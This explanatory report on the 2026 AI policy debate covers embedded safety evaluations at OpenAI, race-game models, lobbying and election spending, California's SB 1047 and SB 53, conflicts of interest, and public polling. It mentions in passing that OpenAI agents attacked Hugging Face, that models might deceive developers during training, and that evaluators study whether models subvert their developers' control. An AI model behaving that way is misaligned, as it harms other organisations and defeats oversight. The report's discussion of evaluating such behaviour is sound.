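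Altman had promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, meaning training in which a model learns from rewards.
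- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that access under the pilot appears much more restricted than Altman promised. For example, Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that OpenAI had not kept the September pledge, though it may have met its commitments under the White House accord. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December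 Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits might leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion.

None of these arrangements limits how fast a company may improve its models. They could later help companies verify that others are keeping to a limit, but OpenAI's restrictions also give its rivals less reason to trust it. The channel that the American and Chinese governments plan for AI incidents would not limit speed either.

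### Is racing really in a country's interest?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that halting the development of superintelligence could serve each country's own interests. In its model, two countries choose between pausing, which is safe, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both fear the catastrophe enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. If they fear it somewhat less, the result is a trust game like the one above. But if the countries are nearly level and value winning more than they fear catastrophe, both race. In a fourth case, the leading country pauses while the other races to overtake it.

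A pause is easier to sustain if being first to build superintelligence brings a smaller advantage. A government that expected to copy the first system within a year would have much less reason to accept a large risk to be first. Nobody knows whether other countries could copy it that soon or whether it would give its owner lasting dominance, and this uncertainty is a serious objection to the claim that countries must race.

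The argument doesn't show that today's governments could pause. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, acknowledge that there currently appears to be little opportunity for a moratorium. They think the opportunity is growing because experts, officials and the public have become more worried. But the players in their model are governments, and Trump's replies suggest that he values the lead more than he fears the danger. A leader with those beliefs should race in almost every version of these games.

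### Could competition reward safety?

Zuckerberg and Huang object instead that companies already have good commercial reasons to be careful. *To regulate or not* (2019) helps to test this with a model of a race in which unsafe developers move faster but risk a setback that destroys their own gains. Suppose a prize is worth 100, and a careful company has a 40% chance of winning it while a reckless one has a 60% chance. If recklessness also brings a 50% chance of an accident that wipes out the company's winnings, it is worth 30 on average, compared with 40 for caution, so the company should be careful. If the accident harms only other people, recklessness is worth 60 on average, and competition favors it.

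Both kinds of accident occur in AI. A bank that buys a customer-service model will notice if the model gives its customers false information, and may change supplier. Competition can also improve safety directly. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit evaluators, and rivals could test one another's models, as Musk suggests, though they would also have an incentive to exaggerate flaws and delay competing products. But buyers can't easily see whether a model deceives its developers during training, and Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran the test that led to the attack.

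## How do money and distrust shape the positions?

Huang, who rejected a general slowdown, sells the chips that AI companies train on, while Amodei's slowdown might preserve his own company's lead. People can say something similar about almost everyone in the debate, and they use such observations to support three separate claims:

- **Financial interests change what people believe.** To show this, researchers would have to compare people who have the same information but different stakes, ideally assigned at random.
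- **Financial interests decide which sincere beliefs get heard.** Spending records are a start, but the money must also change who wins office, who meets officials or which research gets done.
- **Suspicion of interests makes arguments easy to dismiss.** The evidence would be people rejecting an argument from an interested source that they would take seriously from anyone else.

### Can a financial stake change a sincere belief?

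The economist Linda Babcock and colleagues tested this in 1995 with a lawsuit over a road accident. Students paired as plaintiff and defendant read the same evidence and predicted what a judge would award. The plaintiffs predicted much larger awards. The gap between the two sides' predictions was more than twice as large when students learned their roles before reading the evidence as when they learned them afterwards. Of the pairs who knew their roles first, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. Having a side apparently changed how students read the evidence, even though accurate predictions earned a bonus.

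Nobody has assigned jobs at AI companies at random, so the evidence about AI is weaker. People in industry were less worried than safety researchers in Field's survey, but either their salaries or their choice of employer could explain that. Some people also speak against their own interests. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares.)

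### Lobbying

Companies and other groups spent a record $130 million on AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* reports that six large companies paid 324 lobbyists between April and June 2026, about three for every five members of Congress. Meta spent nearly $6 million in those three months, Alphabet (Google's parent) $5.3 million and Microsoft about $3 million. Anthropic spent $1.97 million, more than Nvidia's $1.25 million or OpenAI's $1.2 million. These totals include lobbying on other subjects, such as children's safety online.

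Lobbying spending rose again after the attack on Hugging Face. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million from July to September, 61% more than a year earlier. POGO's figures run higher than Issue One's, so the two series can't be combined. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

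Anthropic is a large exception. Its lobbyists worked on AI safety standards and export controls, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In 2025 it opposed the federal moratorium on state AI laws, while OpenAI and Google supported it, according to Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

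### The midterm elections

The companies and their investors also financed two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes both. One network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest donors.

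Public First wants stronger safeguards. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit at the centre of Public First. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, though Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PACs, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The restriction may matter less than it appears to, because money for a group's other work can free its remaining funds for campaigns.

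AI groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to White's calculation from federal filings in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026). The table shows some of the results, taken from Stan and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | AI money | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
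| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (White's figure is nearly $4.1 million) | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary | Buckhout lost the general election |

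Bores had co-written New York's law on frontier AI. Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. He still lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

These defeats are weak evidence about the influence of money. Democrats did well everywhere, so most Republicans in close races would have lost anyway. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign money can also work by frightening people, an effect that election results don't measure. A state legislator who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to write an AI bill.

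Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors and argues that such money drowns out ordinary Americans. But the donors supported opposing policies. By June, groups that favoured safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). The stronger complaint is that people close to the industry financed so much of both campaigns. Neither side's stated aim was a pause, so supporters of a pause could get little help even if both sides spent equally.

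### California's two bills

California is a better test of whether companies follow their interests, because its legislators debated two bills on the same subject a year apart, both written by State Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law based on a model's size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. He signed the second, SB 53, exactly one year later.

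| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main targets | Models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm; be able to shut the model down | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Independent audits | Every year | Not required |
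| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million |

The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $100 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53, for a model that took $1 billion of computing to train. SB 1047 could also have stopped a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, while SB 53 mainly makes companies disclose what they do.

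OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all opposed SB 1047. OpenAI said the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic first asked for changes, and after legislators made several of them, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported the bill, although xAI would probably have had to comply with it. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also supported it, including some whose employers opposed it.

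Researchers were divided too. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell supported SB 1047. Its opponents included Yann LeCun, who worked for Meta, Andrew Ng, who runs an AI investment fund, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose start-up had money from Andreessen and Horowitz's firm. All three had commercial ties that fit their position. But Li, whose start-up still had the same investors, later helped lead an expert group for Newsom that recommended more transparency and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener used the group's report in writing SB 53.

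Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while technology trade groups opposed it throughout. OpenAI did not endorse it and asked Newsom to treat companies that followed comparable federal or European rules as complying with California's. After he signed the bill, OpenAI and Meta both spoke of it fairly positively.

Commercial interest explains the change between 2024 and 2025 quite well, since large companies objected less to a bill that would cost them less. It does not easily explain why Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell similar products to similar customers, disagreed about the same bill.

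### Do large companies want rules that hurt small ones?

Regulatory capture is the usual explanation for Anthropic's position. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it to their benefit. An established company may gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. For example, a $20 million safety programme would take 0.04% of yearly revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 20% at one with $100 million.

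James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that big companies don't need to capture these rules, because they originated them.

Amodei answered a similar charge in October 2025 by pointing out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue and that start-ups are some of Anthropic's most important customers. This is a strong defence of SB 53 but a weaker defence of a slowdown, which could preserve the leading companies' advantage over competitors of any size.

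Google and Meta both opposed SB 1047, although they were far larger than Anthropic and could more easily afford to comply. If capture were the whole explanation, the largest companies should have been the bill's keenest supporters. Anthropic might still have gained in other ways, since it sells itself as the careful company and already did much of what the bills required. But if it had opposed them, people could just as easily have pointed to the cost of audits. Because financial interest could explain either decision, it is weak evidence of why the company made the one it did.

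Self-interest and sincerity can also coexist. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they could sell more illegal liquor. Anthropic could have both motives, and legislators would still have to work out whether its proposed rules would make AI safer.

### Why few people trust either side

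In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all supported slowing AI development. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, explains why this impressed few people. Anthropic's leaders say their product might destroy humanity, yet Olson expected the company to seek $100 billion from investors within days, at a valuation of $2 trillion. David Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown could preserve the leading companies' advantage. The investor Gavin Baker called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sincere but thought the plan would be good for Anthropic's business.

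The companies had also given up very little by then. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none had named a model it would release later because of the slowdown. A delayed product would have been more convincing than an essay, because a company that was only posing would be reluctant to accept the delay.

Olson found similar distrust of safety organisations, many of which employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, use the companies' models for free and take money from foundations concerned about existential risk. Sceptics said Anthropic and METR had so many financial and personal ties that Anthropic's competitors could never accept METR as an evaluator. Critics also point out that Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, was an early investor in Anthropic.

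Advocates have answered some of these charges. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepts free access. Open Philanthropy has given grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which proposes a halt that would end most of Anthropic's business. Those grants are hard to explain as a plan to enrich Anthropic's investors. Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation co-sponsored SB 1047, had co-founded a company that might have profited from the bill's audits. When critics objected in 2024, he gave up his shares and challenged investors who opposed the bill to do the same.

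Readers often have good reason to be less trusting of someone who stands to gain from being believed. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is very dangerous. If she believes Amodei would warn of danger 60% of the time when it is real and 10% of the time when it is not, his warning should raise her estimate to 40%. If she instead believes that warnings help Anthropic, and that he would give one 90% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it is not, her estimate should rise only to about 14%. Two readers can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same essay because they disagree about whether warnings help Anthropic's business.

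This reasoning applies to claims that people have to take on trust, but it is a poor reason to ignore evidence they can check, such as METR's account of how OpenAI's agents behaved. The Washington Free Beacon's editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) called Amodei a phony and quoted Sacks at length, without examining the risks Amodei had described. Sacks had written that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to slow down because they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He may be right about their motive. But a company faces massive liability only if such an attack is a serious possibility, so his explanation partly supports their warning.

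### Researchers who depend on the companies

Academic researchers could give a more independent view, but many of them need the companies too. Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, so an academic who wants to study a frontier model usually needs a company's permission, and often its computers. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found that, among computer scientists at four leading universities whose funding sources they could identify, more than half had received money from large technology companies.

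Those figures measure how common dependence is, not whether it changes researchers' conclusions. Medicine has better evidence on that question. A 2017 Cochrane review found that manufacturer-funded drug and device studies were 27% more likely than studies with other funding to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Bias may not explain the whole difference, because companies may have chosen to fund more promising products.

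An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat avoided that problem. Factories there had to have their pollution audited, and each normally chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly selected some factories for a system in which the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Still, it is a reason to worry about the White House accord, under which AI companies hire their own auditors.

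Access can influence researchers even without payment, as the Hugging Face investigators acknowledged about their own report. Safety researchers also depend on their funders, and someone whose grant exists because AI might be catastrophic has a reason not to conclude that it is safe. But Rosenberg and colleagues, who were funded by Open Philanthropy, reported that the sceptics had barely changed their views.

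### How well does interest predict position?

It predicts the positions of investors, chipmakers and trade associations fairly well. It also predicts that companies will object less as a bill gets cheaper, as they did in California. It does worse at explaining disagreements between similar companies, and it gets several people wrong, including Kokotajlo, the employees who supported SB 1047 against their employers' wishes and perhaps Musk. (Musk's rivals at OpenAI would have had to comply as well, so a determined cynic can explain his support too.)

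Financial interest is least useful for explaining why people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Most of the sceptics in the forecasting project were superforecasters with no obvious financial reason to think the danger was small, yet their estimates stayed far below the concerned group's. Taking money out of politics might change which group legislators listen to, but it would not bring the groups' forecasts closer together.

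## What does the public understand, and how much does it matter?

Money can determine which opinions legislators hear, but legislators also need votes. A common explanation for the lasting dispute is that most voters find AI too hard to understand, so they give politicians no clear instructions and leave the argument to companies, officials and researchers. This explanation would be wrong if voters had clear wishes despite their limited knowledge, or if clear wishes had little effect on what governments do.

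### What Americans say they want

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, according to a poll of 2,140 adults reported in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, conducted the poll from 24 to 28 September 2026. Two earlier surveys, reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, asked similar questions.

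| Survey | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIMS, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

The questions were worded slightly differently, so the rise since 2023 is approximate. But almost the same share of respondents answered "too fast" in the two 2026 surveys, although Pew also let people say they were not sure.

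*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that all used random samples. In every one, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. Pew asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel, and 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026.

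Americans also agree on some aims. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said it of competing with China, the administration's main reason for refusing to slow down.

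### A different question, a different instruction

Support for a pause depends heavily on what other options a poll offers. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt, reported that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered people four options for the pace of development. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in the same month that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

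These results may be compatible, because the institute asked whether people would support a pause, while Quinnipiac asked which option came closest to their view. Someone who likes a slowdown best might still prefer a pause to carrying on at full speed. A pause has the support of 30% of the public if none of the people who chose a slowdown feel that way, and nearly two-thirds if about three-quarters of them do. A senator who wants a pause and one who wants only a slowdown can therefore both claim public support.

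Wording matters even more for questions about extinction. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In reply, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser fairly concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk, but someone who puts it at 1% could reasonably be somewhat concerned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes another September poll, in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. Far fewer people think extinction is likely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought so in May and June. The attack on Hugging Face came between that poll and the other two, so it may explain some of the difference.

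Polls also differ on which party people trust on AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) puts the Democrats ahead by 42% to 29% among registered voters, with 13% volunteering that there was no difference. In an AP-NORC poll of all adults taken the same month, the parties were almost level at 23% and 21%, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job.

### Worry in other countries

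Americans are unusually worried about AI. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that across 32 countries, almost equal shares of people say AI products make them excited and nervous, and many feel both. On average, people in Asia and Latin America are more excited, while people in Europe and North America are more nervous. Chalfant's *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (2026) reports a separate Gallup survey in which positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. Still, people in many countries are pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs, as the title of Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) indicates.

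The American case suggests that a worried electorate is not enough to produce a law. People are worried about AI in both the European Union and the United States, but the EU regulates it strictly while the United States has no federal law on frontier models. China has binding rules, although Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists its people among the most optimistic in the world. Its case is less informative because its government doesn't depend on competitive elections.

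### The public and the experts

In April 2025, Pew published paired surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, who were people based in the United States who had written or presented work for AI conferences. Both surveys took place in the second half of 2024, so they predate the events of 2026.

| | Public | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
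| Expect AI to be good for the country over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Worry more that government will regulate too little than too much | 58% | 56% |

The experts were much more hopeful about AI than the public was, but almost the same share of each group worried about weak regulation. People can expect a technology to do a lot of good and still want the government to control it, as most do with medicines.

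Knowledge may partly explain why experts are more hopeful about AI than the public, but people who like AI are also more likely to make a career of it. Among the experts, 63% of men expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of women, and a lack of technical knowledge is unlikely to explain that gap.

### What do people know about AI?

Few people can describe how a chatbot works. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked adults what happens when they send ChatGPT a question. The best of the available answers was that it predicts which words should come next, using patterns it has learned. Just over a quarter chose it, while 45% thought that ChatGPT looks up the exact answer in a database and 21% thought it follows a script. (The database answer is less wrong than it used to be, since many chatbots now search the web before replying.)

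People are somewhat better at recognising AI in familiar products. In December 2022 Pew asked roughly 11,000 adults six questions about which everyday products and services, such as fitness trackers and online shopping recommendations, used AI. About 30% answered all six correctly, and about as many got two or fewer right.

Neither test covers what a voter most needs to know to judge the risk of losing control of AI. Someone could explain word prediction perfectly without having heard of alignment. Many of the machine-learning experts in Field's survey would also do badly on a test of safety concepts.

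The evidence is mixed on whether knowledge makes people more or less worried about AI. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported in the *Journal of Marketing* in 2025 that people who scored lower on tests of AI literacy were more willing to use AI, even though they thought it less ethical and feared its effect on humanity more. Tully and her colleagues attribute this willingness to a sense that AI is magical, which fades as people learn how it works. In Field's survey, by contrast, experts who knew more safety concepts were more worried. Both findings can be true, because knowing how a model produces text is different from knowing the arguments about loss of control.

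Using AI is not consistently linked to a better or worse view of it. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 34% of heavy users had a negative view of AI, compared with 47% of light users and 46% of non-users. People who dislike AI presumably use it less, so use may not explain the difference. The relationship is reversed across countries. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future. Gallup (2026) also found that familiarity with AI and negative views of it had both risen in every American age group. Among adults under 30, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

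Americans who have worked in technology appear about as likely as Americans overall to be concerned that some technology will end the human race. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% of Americans have this concern, compared with 43% of those who have ever worked in technology.

### Why everyday use is a poor guide

About one in four American adults uses a chatbot every day, and the most common uses are looking up information and doing work, according to Pew Research Center (2026). These people use finished products with safeguards, mostly for short tasks. They had no access to Mythos when Anthropic held it back, or to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, so nobody could have learned about either from everyday chatbot use.

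A model's abilities are also uneven. It can give the wrong opening hours for a museum and still find a flaw in a company's software, so a person who sees only the first may conclude that AI is too stupid to be dangerous. It is just as easy to overestimate a system, because fluent sentences can make it seem to understand more than it does.

Ambiguous terms add to the confusion. "AI safety" may mean alignment to a researcher, protection from foreign hackers to a minister, and chatbots that don't encourage children to harm themselves to a parent. People who say "keeping AI under human control" is very important may want a doctor to check every automated diagnosis, or they may want to prevent an AI takeover. Since the White House renamed AI "super intelligence", a pollster who asks about superintelligence can't be sure whether respondents will think of a spam filter or a machine that outthinks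 humanity.

### Would more information produce agreement?

According to the deficit model, the public disagrees with experts because it lacks information, so explaining the science will bring agreement. Social scientists have tested this idea on other technologies for decades, mostly with disappointing results. In 2008 Nick Allum and colleagues combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more science had slightly more favourable attitudes to it. The correlation was about 0.08, so knowledge accounted for less than 1% of the variation in attitudes.

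Information can even increase disagreement. In 2009 Dan Kahan and colleagues studied about 1,800 Americans, most of whom knew little about nanotechnology, and gave some of them a short, balanced account of its risks and benefits. Among those who received no information, opinions of the technology differed little by cultural outlook. Among those who read the account, people who favoured free markets and traditional authority saw more benefit, and people with egalitarian views saw more danger. In a later study of climate change, Kahan's group found that the people with the best scientific knowledge and numerical skills were the most divided.

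Distrust can matter more than ignorance. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the British government restricted the sale of sheep from parts of Cumbria and told farmers that the ban would last about three weeks, but the last restrictions didn't end until 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that farmers doubted the scientists partly because the scientists had made confident predictions that proved wrong and had ignored what farmers knew about local soil and grazing. AI companies have a similar problem. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so more explanation from the companies may persuade few people.

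Ignorance still matters in some disputes. Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2019 that the strongest opponents of genetically modified food knew the least about genetics but thought they knew the most. Even so, the deficit model applies only where experts agree. Most scientists agree that approved genetically modified foods are safe to eat, but a voter who studied AI risk closely would encounter the same dispute that forecasters failed to settle in eight weeks of argument.

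AI could also become more partisan as voters learn more about it. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, quoted by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, finds the relative lack of polarisation on AI striking. The gap between the parties is small on some questions but already large on others. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

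### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think the public hears too much about the wrong danger. After the 2023 letter calling for a pause, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored harms that AI systems were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. An editorial in *Nature* that June made a similar case. These critics argue that people and governments can attend to only a few problems at once, and that extinction is so dramatic it will draw attention away from discrimination and surveillance. Companies may benefit, because a debate about future machines distracts from what their current products do.

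Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this argument in three online experiments, published in 2025, with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits, then measured how worried participants were about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines people read, they remained much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

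These experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which one worry displaces another. But participants could rate every risk as serious, whereas a committee has limited time for hearings. If it devotes six of its ten hearings to rogue agents, it has only four left for everything else, even if every member cares about discrimination as much as before. The experiments also measured reactions to only a few headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect.

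The international safety report and Britain's AI institute both narrowed their focus, moving away from bias, though the official reasons had little to do with extinction. The public still worries about human misuse of AI. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose in September, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents harming it.

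### From worry to votes

Voters were worried about AI long before it affected how they voted. In 2021, Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI already outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned. Yet in Jain's poll in May and June 2026, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Even among those who thought AI would probably cause human extinction, more than nine in ten left it out of their top two, so politicians could ignore it with little risk of losing these voters.

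That changed during 2026, partly because of more immediate issues than loss of control. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres had become a prominent issue in major races before the midterms, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed building new ones in their area. By late September, 71% of registered voters told Quinnipiac they preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, though those voters may still choose a candidate based on other issues, such as the cost of living.

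Voters also wanted something that many different laws could provide. In the same month's poll of adults, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. The MONITOR Act would do that, but supporters of a much weaker law could claim that theirs would too. Voters were also divided on whether to work with other governments. Fox News (2026) found in May that 51% wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act alone.

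Most voters don't need to settle such details. People who know no pharmacology still expect the government to test drugs, and legislators and regulators decide how. The public is about as clear on what it wants for AI. It wants slower development and independent checks, and it is willing to give up some speed to get them. This suggests that the public doesn't favor a wait-and-see approach, though it doesn't show that waiting is a mistake.

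Even if the public had said clearly what it wanted on AI, that might not have been enough to produce a law. In April 2013, polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, but a bill to extend the checks failed in the Senate because it won 54 votes and needed 60. That support was broad and specific, yet it could not get the bill past one veto point. The public's wish for AI guardrails is vaguer, so it is unlikely to force a law through several.

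Limited public understanding therefore explains some of the delay, especially before 2026, and it leaves politicians free to call very different bills "guardrails". It explains much less of the disagreement. The people who wrote and criticised the three bills before Congress know far more about AI than most voters, and still disagree about who should test a model and who should have the power to stop it.
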